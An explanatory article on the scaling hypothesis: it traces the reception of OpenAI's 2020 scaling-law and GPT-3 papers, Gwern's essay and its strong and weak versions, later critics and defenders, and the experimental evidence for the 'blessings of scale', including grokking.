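# How GPT-3 made the scaling hypothesis popular on LessWrong and independent blogs

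## The scaling results and GPT-3 as readers met them in 2020

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that training ever larger versions of simple neural networks on enough varied data will make them generally intelligent. A few researchers had believed some version of it for decades, but it found a much wider readership in 2020, after the research company OpenAI published two papers. One reported how steadily language models improve as they grow, and the other presented GPT-3, a model about 117 times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2. Neither paper contains the claim that size alone would produce general intelligence. The public argument for it came largely from the forum LessWrong and a handful of independent blogs. Its best-known statement is the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen.

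### How researchers score a language model

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are whole words or fragments of words, averaging about 4.3 characters in OpenAI's data. Parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Training changes them little by little so that the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Researchers often measure it in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a full day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

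The usual score is the cross-entropy loss. To compute it, a researcher takes text from outside the training data and averages −log p over all its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually occurred. Lower is better, and a model that was always certain and always right would score zero. Natural logarithms give the loss in nats, and logarithms to base 2 give it in bits. A model that is, on average, as unsure as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens has a perplexity of 10 and a loss of 2.30 nats, or 3.32 bits, per token. A loss figure therefore means little without its unit, which essays of the period do not always give. Some writers also count per character rather than per token. At 4.3 characters to the token, 3.32 bits per token come to about 0.77 bits per character.

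### What OpenAI measured in January 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained a large number of transformers, the type of network behind all the GPT models, and recorded the loss of each in nats. Their text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion (leaving out the parameters that merely encode the vocabulary), and the datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. Three simple formulas fitted the results, each for the case where only one resource is in short supply:

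- L = (N₀/N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters;
- L = (D₀/D)^0.095, where D is the number of tokens in the dataset;
- L = (C₀/C)^0.050, where C is the compute, spent in the most efficient way.

N₀, D₀ and C₀ are fitted constants. A relation of this form is called a power law. Multiplying the resource by a given factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor, so the relation appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Doubling the parameters, for example, multiplies the loss by 0.95. The first formula gives a loss of 2.30 nats for a model of GPT-2's size, equivalent to the perplexity of 10 in the example above, and about 1.60 nats for a model 117 times larger, if data are unlimited. The loss falls regularly but slowly, and by the third formula, halving it takes about a million times as much compute.

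Kaplan and colleagues found that, with the parameter count fixed, varying the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly. They also advised that when compute grows tenfold, the model should be about five times larger and the training data only about twice as large. Hoffmann and colleagues revised this allocation in 2022, as *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) recounts.

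Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign that the lines were bending, but they knew the lines had to bend eventually, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can reach a loss of zero. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) describes how later researchers added a constant to the formula for the loss that no amount of scale removes. In the 2020 paper the problem appears as a contradiction between two of the fitted laws. At large enough scale, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. The two laws cross at 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to fail at or before that point.

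These experiments measured only loss on text, including kinds of text absent from the training data. They did not show whether a model with a lower loss answers questions or reasons any better. Kaplan and colleagues left that for others to investigate, and warned that smooth improvement in the loss might hide abrupt changes in what models can do. They also had no theory of why the power laws hold, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* still treated that question as open in 2025.

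### What GPT-3 was

In OpenAI's next paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) addressed both gaps, the range and the abilities. They trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters and tested them on several dozen language tasks. The largest is called GPT-3. The biggest earlier dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, was Microsoft's Turing-NLG, with 17 billion. The design was nearly the same as GPT-2's. They trained the models only to predict the next token, using 300 billion tokens mostly from a filtered crawl of the web, with smaller shares from pages linked on Reddit, books and Wikipedia.

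Brown and colleagues put GPT-3's training compute at several thousand petaflop/s-days, compared with tens for GPT-2, and Gwern's essay gives the figure as 3,640. The January paper's rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per training token, gives nearly the same figure, since 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion is about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, or a little over 3,640 petaflop/s-days. GPT-3's compute was therefore within a factor of three of the point where Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to break down, which in January they had placed many orders of magnitude away. Their estimate of that point had a wide margin, so GPT-3 was not a decisive test, but the loss stayed close to the predicted line over two further orders of magnitude of compute. Brown and colleagues mention a possible slight bend.

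Users give GPT-3 a task by writing a text for it to continue. In an example from the blogger nostalgebraist (2020), the prompt lists questions about the capitals of France, Spain and Lithuania, each with its answer, and ends with the same question about Brazil, so the natural continuation is the answer. This is called few-shot prompting. Brown and colleagues typically supplied between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fit into the 2,048 tokens that the model can take in at once. In the one-shot setting they supplied one example, and in the zero-shot setting only an instruction. None of these methods changes the model's weights. The standard method until then had been fine-tuning, in which a developer trains the model further on thousands of labelled examples of a single task.

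On average, scores rose with model size, and rose faster when the prompt included examples, although on some tasks even the largest model did little better than chance. Brown and colleagues called this use of examples meta-learning, or learning how to learn, but left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. They expected scaling up pure text prediction to run into limits and thought it would probably have to be combined with another method. They wrote only that very large language models "may be an important ingredient" in general language systems.

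### From the paper to the press

People who disagreed about GPT-3's importance mostly wrote on a few connected sites. LessWrong is a group blog and forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, where many AI safety researchers post. Gwern publishes long essays on his own site, gwern.net, and in 2020 also sent out a monthly newsletter. In *May 2020 News* (2020), he wrote that the mailing list had just reached its provider's limit of 5,000 subscribers. nostalgebraist, also pseudonymous, worked in machine learning, wrote about language models on Tumblr, and ran a bot there that used GPT-2. Slate Star Codex was the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, and many of its readers also read LessWrong.

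OpenAI put the GPT-3 paper online on 28 May 2020, without a blog post or press campaign. Within days nostalgebraist had written two critical Tumblr posts and combined them on LessWrong as "GPT-3: a disappointing paper", while Gwern's May newsletter took the opposite view. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern remembered disappointment as the consensus, but opinion was more divided, at least on LessWrong. Several replies to nostalgebraist defended the paper, and the one with the most votes during the argument, by Daniel Kokotajlo, saw GPT-3 as confirming a prediction.

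In June OpenAI announced an API, a commercial service through which approved users could send prompts to GPT-3 without receiving the model. Outsiders could now try it, and some published the results. The effect on the press shows in the headlines that Dale (2020) collected in *GPT-3* at the end of the year. ZDNet ran an article on 1 June, but the pieces in *MIT Technology Review*, *Wired*, the BBC, *The New York Times* and *The Verge* all date from between 20 and 30 July, more than seven weeks after the paper. Some accounts have since given GPT-3 itself a later date. Dale writes that OpenAI announced it in June, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) puts its unveiling in July, which suggests that most people date GPT-3 from the service rather than the paper.

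In July, LessWrong threads also turned to whether somebody could build a far larger model straight away. In September, Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Later in the autumn, Henighan and other OpenAI researchers reported similar scaling laws for images, video and mathematics. Gwern was watching for imitators, and on 26 October he noted that no new model had passed even the 17 billion parameters of Turing-NLG. When Dale's article appeared in a Cambridge University Press journal on 15 December, would-be users still had to join a waiting list. Dale judged GPT-3 the most significant AI news event of the year by column inches. He referred readers to Gwern's website for samples and technical discussion.

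Specialists' views had shifted somewhat by then. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, a record of a discussion among researchers published in February 2021, reports that participants called it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and data. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models.

### The dates inside Gwern's essay

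*The Scaling Hypothesis* has to be used carefully as evidence of what people believed in 2020, because Gwern kept adding to it for years. The earliest version is the commentary on GPT-3 in *May 2020 News*, and Gwern later gave it its own page. A bibliography that lists the essay as Branwen (2020), *The scaling hypothesis*, dates all of it to 28 May 2020, the day of the GPT-3 paper, but much of the current page must have been written later.

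| Passage on today's page | Date | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's quiet release | Late May or early June 2020 | Jukebox, an OpenAI music model from that spring, came out "just weeks ago" |
| Remark in the abstract that GPT-3 finally drew public notice | Summer 2020 or later | Refers to people trying the model through the API |
| Challenge to name another dense model of 17 billion parameters | About late August 2020 | "A quarter year on from GPT-3" |
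| Note that no new model has passed Turing-NLG | 26 October 2020 | Date in the text |
| Footnote on researchers who will not predict what larger models will do | December 2020 | Date in the text |
| Appendix on whether models become agents | 2022 or later | Discusses SayCan, a robot system from 2022 |
| Links to a follow-up essay and to the scenario *AI 2027* | 2022 to 2025 | Dates of the linked works |
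| "Roughly, yes", in answer to a question about an arms race | 19 October 2025 | Signed and dated editor's note |

Outside sources help date some other passages. For instance, the lines about which organisations might follow OpenAI also appear in a comment that Gwern posted on LessWrong in July 2020. A single citation is weaker evidence. The explanation of how networks move from memorising to general rules cites a 2021 paper, but Gwern may have added the citation to an older paragraph. Much of the central argument is undated, and the current page does not show whether a given sentence dates from May 2020 or a later revision.

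## What the scaling hypothesis claims, in its strong and weak versions

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern states the claim more carefully and calls it the strong scaling hypothesis. It holds that once someone finds a scalable architecture, meaning a network design that handles many kinds of data in much the same way, researchers can simply train larger and larger networks. His examples are convolutions, long the standard design for images, and self-attention, the mechanism on which transformers rely. The hypothesis predicts that more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because, for a large enough network, it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data at once. Gwern compares this to the way human brains look much like scaled-up primate brains.

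Short versions of the strong scaling hypothesis usually omit that at least one major invention may be needed before scaling starts. The hypothesis also requires plentiful and varied data, so it does not imply that a huge network trained on a narrow dataset will become intelligent.

The weak scaling hypothesis is Gwern's name for what he took to be the view at DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, and especially of its head, Demis Hassabis. On this view, researchers must still find the right algorithms for general intelligence and tune them one at a time, rebuilding a mammal's brain module by module. Each module will be very large and expensive, and compute matters largely because it helps researchers find the algorithms. The view also holds that human intelligence has no special ingredient, so an artificial rat would already be most of the way to an artificial person. Gwern expected this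 programme to take another decade or two. He was writing as an outsider and was unsure whether Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, shared the view.

Both versions require enormous networks, but they differ over where abilities such as planning, exploration and long-term memory come from. According to the strong version, training produces them once the network and its data are large enough, while according to the weak version, researchers must work out how to build them in.

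### Five claims under one name

In 2020, people who argued about "scaling" often treated it as a single proposition. It contains at least five:

1. The loss of language models keeps falling along the fitted curve.
2. Useful abilities improve as the loss falls.
3. New abilities appear that nobody designed.
4. This continues all the way to general intelligence.
5. Getting there is affordable and will happen soon.

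Of the hypothesis's claims, OpenAI's two papers best support the one that loss falls with scale, since GPT-3's loss was close to the trend line. Even so, they don't establish that the trend will continue for long. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that the loss at the point where their scaling laws contradict each other, about 1.7 nats per token, might be the lowest that transformer language models can reach, because language itself is partly unpredictable. The curve fitted to the GPT-3 models gives a loss of about 1.73 at GPT-3's compute. Taken at face value, the two numbers would mean that GPT-3's loss had almost no room left to fall. However, they come from different collections of text, and the first is very rough.

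Brown and colleagues had good evidence that lower loss went with greater ability on average, but poor evidence of this for some tasks. One of their tests, LAMBADA, requires a model to predict the last word of a passage using the context of the whole paragraph. Other researchers had noted that a recent doubling of model size raised the best score by only 1.5 percentage points, and had concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was not the way forward. GPT-3 then scored 76% without examples and 86% with them, against a previous best of 68%. But it stayed near chance on tasks including judging whether one sentence implies another and whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, so a lower loss did not guarantee improvement in any particular skill.

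GPT-3 only partly supported the claim that scale produces undesigned abilities. Nobody built few-shot learning into its architecture, but OpenAI had already seen traces of it in GPT-2 and trained the larger models partly to find out whether it would grow. Gwern knew of no one who had predicted quantitatively where it would appear. Kaplan and colleagues had compared the problem to economics, where smooth growth in total output does not indicate which technologies will produce it. The comparison weakens confident forecasts that a given ability will or will not emerge, since a smooth curve cannot show either.

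Neither paper supports the step to general intelligence, and Brown and colleagues expected pure text prediction to hit limits for three reasons. The training objective gives every token the same weight, although some matter far more than others. A useful assistant has to pursue goals as well as predict. Text also leaves out much of what people learn from seeing and handling the world. Gwern was more hopeful but did not claim that enlarging GPT-3 would be enough. He asked himself whether GPT was part of general intelligence and answered, "Not the whole picture, but a big part."

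The claim about cost and timing is almost entirely Gwern's. He thought models with trillions of parameters could be built for $10 million to $100 million, but that predicting text as well as a person does would cost far more. In a footnote, he guessed that GPT-3's error was about twice a human's and extended the scaling curve to human-level error, which would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, or roughly $10 trillion at 2020 prices. If the cost of a given level of performance halved every 16 months, that would fall to about $1 billion by 2038. If the compute of the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest run would reach the required compute in 2027. Gwern called the extrapolation irresponsible and noted that most people expected the compute trend to break soon. The eleven-year gap between the dates depends on how much money people are willing to spend, which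 scaling laws don't predict.

### Moravec, Sutton and the believers at OpenAI

The idea that computing power sets the pace of AI is much older than GPT-3. Gwern's favourite forerunner is Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec started from the retina, one of the few pieces of nervous tissue whose job engineers had reproduced. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and movement, ten times a second. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about 1,000 MIPS, or a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 100 million MIPS. Moravec extrapolated the fall in computer prices and expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s.

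Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounts that he put the brain at a trillion operations a second in the 1970s, ten trillion in the mid-1980s and a hundred trillion in the 1990s. His expected date for affordable hardware hardly changed, because the price of computing also fell faster than he had assumed. The last estimate is for running a mind, and training one takes far more computation. GPT-3's training would have taken a single machine of that speed about a century, if one instruction counts as one operation. Moravec expected manufacturers to train robots' programs at the factory, perhaps on supercomputers a thousand times as powerful as the machines in the robots, and then copy the results. Such a supercomputer could have trained GPT-3 in about five weeks.

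Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, disagreed with him. McCarthy thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, which he humorously put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. In an exchange published as Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked why, if progress depended on the power of the typical researcher's computer, the field shouldn't give supercomputers to a few researchers and dismiss the rest. His question points to a weakness in the historical argument. AI improved as hardware got faster, but many people were also inventing methods during those decades, and the correlation alone cannot separate the effect of hardware from the effect of new methods.

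The timing of GPT-3 fits Moravec's hardware forecast quite well, but he did not expect anything like it. He thought that McCarthy and others had made a giant mistake in trying to copy the conscious surface of human thought, and he proposed building robots in stages that paralleled the evolution of the brain. The most famous evidence for scaling came instead from a program that had only ever processed text.

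Rich Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, made a related argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), drawing on the history of AI research in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He did not mention language models. In each field, he wrote, researchers first built human knowledge of the subject into their systems. This helped for a while and then stopped helping, and a general method that could use far more computation overtook it. He wrote that search, which examines many possibilities, and learning are two classes of method that seem to improve without limit as computation grows.

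Gwern sometimes writes "the Bitter Lesson/scaling hypothesis" as if the two were the same, but Sutton made a weaker claim, about which kind of method wins in the long run. Someone can accept all his examples and still believe that a better general method will replace transformers, or that the method needed for general intelligence does not exist yet. Sutton also wanted agents that make their own discoveries, and training a model to predict human writing is at best an indirect route to that.

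OpenAI treated the belief as a working assumption. Gwern singles out Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, who both co-wrote the GPT-3 paper. Gwern quotes Sutskever as saying that the ideas behind deep learning had long existed, but that the field had lacked data, compute and finally conviction. Some of OpenAI's conviction came from OpenAI Five, its program that learned to play the video game Dota 2 by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, recalled people saying that current reinforcement learning had no chance at the game, and his surprise when existing methods worked extremely well at a large enough scale. So OpenAI's bet, as Gwern described it, was on simple reinforcement learning on top of large, simple networks, which is broader than a bet on predicting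 text.

Gwern came late to the idea. When he became interested in AI in the 2000s, he thought talk of scaling was numerology, because nobody had a general algorithm that improved with more computing power. Even in 2020 he expected GPT-3 to have closer to 100 billion parameters. Results from models such as Turing-NLG had led him to think that the gains from scale were starting to shrink, and that by 100 billion parameters further growth might be hard to justify. GPT-3 went well past that size and proved him wrong. His change of mind is more persuasive than a lifelong believer's satisfaction would be, although he wrote this account of his expectations after the result.

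### Do newer training methods count as scaling?

Since 2022, developers have made their best systems by adding several techniques to text prediction, rather than only enlarging GPT-3. Whether the results confirm the scaling hypothesis depends on whether one holds the strong or the weak version.

Human feedback is the easiest case. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the ones those people prefer. Brown and colleagues proposed this in 2020, along with using reinforcement learning and adding images. Its adoption is evidence against the view that text prediction is sufficient, but hardly against the strong hypothesis. That hypothesis requires a scalable architecture and varied data, and doesn't specify what the network must be trained to do.

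Reinforcement learning on reasoning is harder to assign to either version of the hypothesis. A model writes out its working on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or code, and training reinforces the attempts that reach the right answer. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, is an early example. The method combines learning and search, both of which Sutton recommended. Gwern had imagined something like it in 2020, with a transformer 100 times the size of GPT-3, trained on 100 times the data, including video and robotics, as the backbone of an agent that learns and plans across thousands of tasks "such as coding". His "Roughly, yes" of October 2025 refers to this forecast. But somebody had to discover how to make the method work, as the weak hypothesis predicts. The scaling laws of 2020 also have no term for it, since a model can become much better at proving theorems without becoming any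 better at predicting web pages.

Tool use fits the strong hypothesis least well. When a model passes a sum to a Python interpreter or looks up a fact in a search engine, part of the competence lies in software that people wrote by hand. A defender can answer that people use calculators too, and that learning when to use one is a general skill. That is a fair reply if the question is whether the whole system is intelligent, but it does not support the claim that a large enough network develops everything it needs internally.

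A mixture-of-experts network consists of many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them, so it can have a vast number of parameters but use only a small fraction at a time. In 2020 Gwern refused to count these models as rivals to GPT-3, writing that their parameters did little and that such a model resembled a few hundred shallow models glued together. He was still doubtful in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* in 2022, though he thought the designs might at last become useful. A later note there reports that the leading models of 2025 use many small experts around a dense core and scarcely resemble the earlier kind. The success of these designs makes parameter counts a poor measure of scale, but it is weak evidence about whether scale is enough, because the designs are mainly a way to get more out of the same compute.

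Parameter counts had already lost some of their meaning by then. After Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that developers had been training large models on too little data, Gwern predicted that dense models would stop growing and that Google's PaLM would remain the largest. Compute is a better measure, but it too is imperfect. In September 2025, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, because reinforcement learning after the text-prediction stage was giving better returns than more text prediction. A stronger model from a smaller training run is a clear counterexample to the idea that each advance needs a bigger run. It is still compatible with the view that compute drives progress in the long run, since a new method can yield quick gains at first and then need more and more compute, as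 the old one did.

The scaling hypothesis is impossible to refute if every method that uses a lot of compute counts as scaling, but the industry has already abandoned it if only GPT-3's recipe counts. A more useful test is whether each addition to that recipe is a single procedure that improves many skills and keeps improving them as compute grows. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems does fairly well by this test, although many valuable tasks have no answer a program can check. If progress stopped without a special module for memory or planning, that would be evidence for the weak hypothesis.

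### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Samuel Albanie, a computer-vision researcher, published one of the most enthusiastic recent defences of scaling in December 2025. New Savanna's blog post *The compute theory of everything* (2026) quotes it at length. Albanie had spent months at Oxford designing specialised vision networks when, in early 2021, a simple system trained with far more compute beat them. He reports that many senior engineers had a similar shock in 2025, and that colleagues who had been publicly sceptical quietly began using language models in their daily work. He traces what he calls the Compute Theory of Everything to Moravec's 1976 essay. His testimony is good evidence that the systems had become useful to experts, but it cannot show how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from new training methods.

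The blogger who quoted him disagreed, replying that compute is necessary but not sufficient because language models are a limited architecture. Several older statements collected on the same blog make similar arguments. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in June 2024 that there was "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI", or artificial general intelligence. Their main argument was that scaling laws describe only how well a model predicts the next word, while the appearance of new abilities follows no known law, so past success does not guarantee future success. This is a strong objection to inferring general intelligence directly from a falling loss. They also pointed to a trend towards smaller models, but this is weaker evidence because, as they noted, developers were training those models for longer.

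In November 2024, machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich described a history in three phases. At first the dominant view was that scaling is all you need. The second phase added external resources such as search and Python interpreters, and the third added extra computation while the model works out its answer. He concluded that a language model is one part of a complete cognitive system, and that combining it with mechanisms from older research on cognitive architectures would probably produce general intelligence. This is close to the weak hypothesis, although Dietterich was describing developments that Gwern counts in favour of the strong one.

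Amodei, by then head of the AI company Anthropic, made the believers' case in an April 2024 interview that New Savanna also excerpts. He expected capability to keep rising smoothly with each generation of models, while the cost of a training run rose from about $100 million to $1 billion and then to $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. He said he was assuming by induction that the predictions would stay right, because they had been right for the last few years.

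Sutskever has moved somewhat from his 2020 position. In late 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, which was now ending and would be followed by an age of research. He argued that scaling up the current recipe another 100 times would not transform everything and that progress again depended on ideas, though he did not say that scaling had failed. This is awkward for the strong hypothesis, because Gwern had presented Sutskever's conviction as OpenAI's great advantage.

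Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, goes further and rejects language models as a path to human-level intelligence. He argues that a system must learn how the physical world behaves from video and other sensory data, because text describes it in too little detail. Brown and colleagues had listed the same gap among GPT-3's limitations, but they expected to fill it by adding images to a language model, whereas LeCun wants a different kind of system. Because the strong hypothesis is conditional on the right architecture and data, a person could accept LeCun's objection and still believe that scaling would suffice once the right design was available.

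Evidence may resolve some of the disagreement. Today's models do most of their learning before release, while people keep learning from daily experience. In 2022 Gwern predicted that large models would learn continually if developers simply kept training them on new data. He later noted that research still strongly supports this but that nobody yet uses it in practice. In the same 2022 essay, he predicted that images altered to deceive vision models would no longer fool the largest ones, even without special defences. In 2025 he noted that this remains unproven and that researchers have dropped the question, partly because attention shifted to small models.

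## The blessings-of-scale argument

Gwern's main evidence for the strong scaling hypothesis was a pattern he saw across deep learning, which he called the blessings of scale. In most research, small problems are manageable and large ones are impossible, but he argues in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that with neural networks, hard problems are easier than easy ones. A task that nobody can solve with a small network and a few examples may become straightforward with millions or billions of examples. Training also gets faster, steadier and more successful as the network, the data and the problem grow. He lists the blessings in order: first stability, when training stops breaking down; then generalisation, when the network does well on cases outside its training data; and finally meta-learning, when it learns new tasks from a few examples.

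One paragraph of the essay names more than twenty systems as evidence. In the original papers, "scale" can mean network size, the number of training examples, the length of training, or batch size (the number of examples the network processes between weight updates). Increasing one of these without the others sometimes made results worse.

### What the original studies varied and found

Two of Gwern's examples of stability involve very large batches. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) studies generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and a second, the discriminator, is trained to tell them from real ones. Their training is notorious for breaking down. Using a batch eight times larger raised the Inception Score, a rough measure of how recognisable and varied the images are, by 46%. Making the networks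 50% wider raised it by another 21%.

But the larger runs were less stable. Training lasted the full million steps with the smaller batches, but collapsed after about 732,000 steps with the largest batch and about 295,000 with the wider networks. Brock and colleagues had to score copies saved just before the collapse. Restricting the discriminator could prevent this, but at the standard setting it cut the score by 45%. The collapses stopped when they moved from ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, to a collection of 292 million. Gwern accurately cites the system, BigGAN, for its stability on the larger dataset, but he does not mention that larger networks and batches had made it unstable on ImageNet.

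His other example is OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 program. Gwern writes that its training stabilises at batches of millions because of gradient noise. Each batch gives an estimate of how to adjust the weights, and if situations in the game vary a lot, small batches give poor estimates. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) introduced a measure of this noise that roughly indicates the batch size above which extra examples stop helping much. The measure was at least 10 million for the full game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that a batch eight times larger reached a given level of skill about 2.5 times faster early in training. The larger batch saved time but used about three times as much computation. The experiment measured only speed, so it doesn't show whether larger batches make training more stable.

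The evidence on generalisation is better. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built CoinRun, a simple game with computer-generated levels. They trained eight agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and a ninth on an unlimited supply, then tested all nine on new levels. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones. The gap was still noticeable at 16,000, and the agent with unlimited levels did best.

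In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the experiment to the 16 Procgen games and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In many of the games, scores on the training levels also rose once the set was large enough, even though the number of training steps stayed the same. This is the clearest case of a harder problem being easier to learn. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set acts as a curriculum, because skills learned on some levels help with others. Larger networks also learned faster and generalised better, while the smallest almost completely failed to train.

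Methods other than scaling also helped. With just 500 CoinRun levels, Cobbe and colleagues narrowed the gap by masking parts of the picture, penalising large weights or making some of the agent's actions random. They also saw diminishing returns from networks larger than their biggest standard design.

For images, Gwern cites work on transfer, in which a network trains on one large collection and then adapts to other tasks. In *Big Transfer (BiT)*, Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) trained networks of five sizes on collections of 1.28 million, 14.2 million and 300 million images. The largest network, trained on the largest collection, reached 72% accuracy on ImageNet after seeing only five labelled photographs of each kind of object. But the smallest network could do worse after training on 300 million images than on 14 million. A laboratory that tried only this network would have concluded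 that more data was useless. Progress on the largest collection could also look flat after eight GPU-weeks of training, though it was obvious after eight GPU-months. Both results support Gwern's view that researchers often gave up on scaling too early.

*On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Djolonga, Yung et al., 2020) tested networks on pictures unlike their training data, including blurred photographs, video frames and objects in odd poses. About ten times as much data and ten times as much training cut errors by 20% to 30% on most tests, and a larger network cut them by 5% to 20%. Scores on ordinary ImageNet pictures improved much less, so the usual benchmark did not show most of the benefit. But training the large network for very long on too little data increased errors, which again suggests that network size, data and training have to grow together.

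Gwern's evidence for meta-learning comes from GPT-3 and from systems such as Dactyl, OpenAI's robot hand. OpenAI trained Dactyl in millions of randomised simulations, and its network learned to test how the hand was behaving and adjust. Gwern also quotes Matthew Botvinick of DeepMind, who says that meta-learning inevitably arises when reinforcement learning shapes a system's memory and the system trains on a series of related tasks. Botvinick's conditions do not include size. His remark supports the view that varied tasks produce meta-learning, and a large network may matter mainly because it can cope with the variety.

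### Why a general rule might win

Gwern suggests an explanation that combines several existing ideas. He starts by claiming that a large network contains a vast number of smaller sub-models, each a possible way of fitting the data. Many fit the training examples but would fail on new ones. Because they fail in different ways, their errors tend to average out when the network combines them, which leaves it biased toward simple solutions.

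Early in training, a network learns sub-models that memorise examples or rely on superficial cues, because these are quicker to learn than the best ones. If the data are scarce or training is short, learning stops there. With large and varied data, a memorising sub-model has to keep growing, while a general rule stays the same size. Eventually the rule becomes the most compact way to predict the data, and the network may switch to it abruptly. Gwern explains meta-learning in the same way. If the data contain many slightly different tasks, one method for working out what each task requires is more compact than a separate rule for every task.

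Addition illustrates the trade-off. There are 900 three-digit numbers, which make 810,000 ordered pairs to add. The sums run from 200 to 1,998, so each takes about 11 bits to store, and a table of all the answers would fill a little over a megabyte. The method taught in schools needs only the sums of 100 pairs of digits and a rule for carrying. It also works for four-digit numbers, for which a table would need 81 million entries, a hundred times as many.

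Gwern guessed that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space that the general procedure for addition takes up. If the true figure is 50,000, memorising the sums of two-digit numbers takes less space than the procedure, because there are only 8,100 pairs. Memorising the sums of three-digit numbers would take about 16 times as much space as the procedure.

The example also reveals a weakness in the explanation. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, ample room for a one-megabyte table, so lack of space cannot by itself have forced it to learn addition. A better reason is that it saw most of its training text no more than once. A stored answer helps only if the same sum comes up again, whereas a procedure helps with every new sum. If this is right, the variety of the data matters more than Gwern's remarks about storage suggest. GPT-3's accuracy fell sharply as numbers got longer,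 which suggests it had not learned the complete procedure, although the way it splits numbers into tokens may partly explain the drop.

### Testing the explanation

The claim about sub-models is the hardest part to test, because nobody can list them. Gwern draws partly on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which has experimental support. In 2018, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin showed that large networks often contain much smaller ones that do about as well when trained alone from the same starting weights. This shows that useful sub-networks exist, but not that a large network works by averaging over countless sub-models.

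A crowd of sub-models may not be needed to explain why large networks generalise. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University argued that they generalise because they can represent almost anything but have a mild preference for simple solutions that fit the data. He pointed out that much simpler statistical models behave in similarly puzzling ways. His explanation agrees with Gwern's about simplicity.

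The Procgen experiments support the claim that shallow solutions come first. When Cobbe and colleagues presented the levels in a fixed order, agents became competent at the first several and appeared to be making progress. Tests on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general. BigGAN's discriminator also memorised its training set. It classified more than 98% of ImageNet training images correctly, but did no better than chance on images it had not seen.

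The best evidence for a switch from memorising to a general rule came after the first version of Gwern's essay. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small, artificial datasets. The networks learned the training examples perfectly but at first performed at chance on unseen ones. Much later in training, some reached perfect accuracy on the unseen examples too, which Power and colleagues named grokking. With smaller datasets, the networks needed more training before this change, as Gwern's explanation predicts, because a small dataset puts less pressure on a network to stop memorising.

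In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, did its sums. It treated numbers as rotations around a circle. The circuit for this developed gradually while the model still did poorly on unseen sums. Accuracy jumped when weight decay, a pressure during training towards smaller weights, removed the memorised answers. This is close to the sequence Gwern described, except that the general rule did not appear suddenly.

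Other experiments make grokking look less special. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) traced it to the overall size of a network's weights. Large weights allow a network to fit its training data, but accuracy on new data is best at an intermediate size. A network whose weights start too large can therefore memorise its training data quickly, then improve slowly on new data as the weights shrink. Using this idea, Liu and colleagues produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on artificial data. The long delay therefore results partly from how researchers set up the training.

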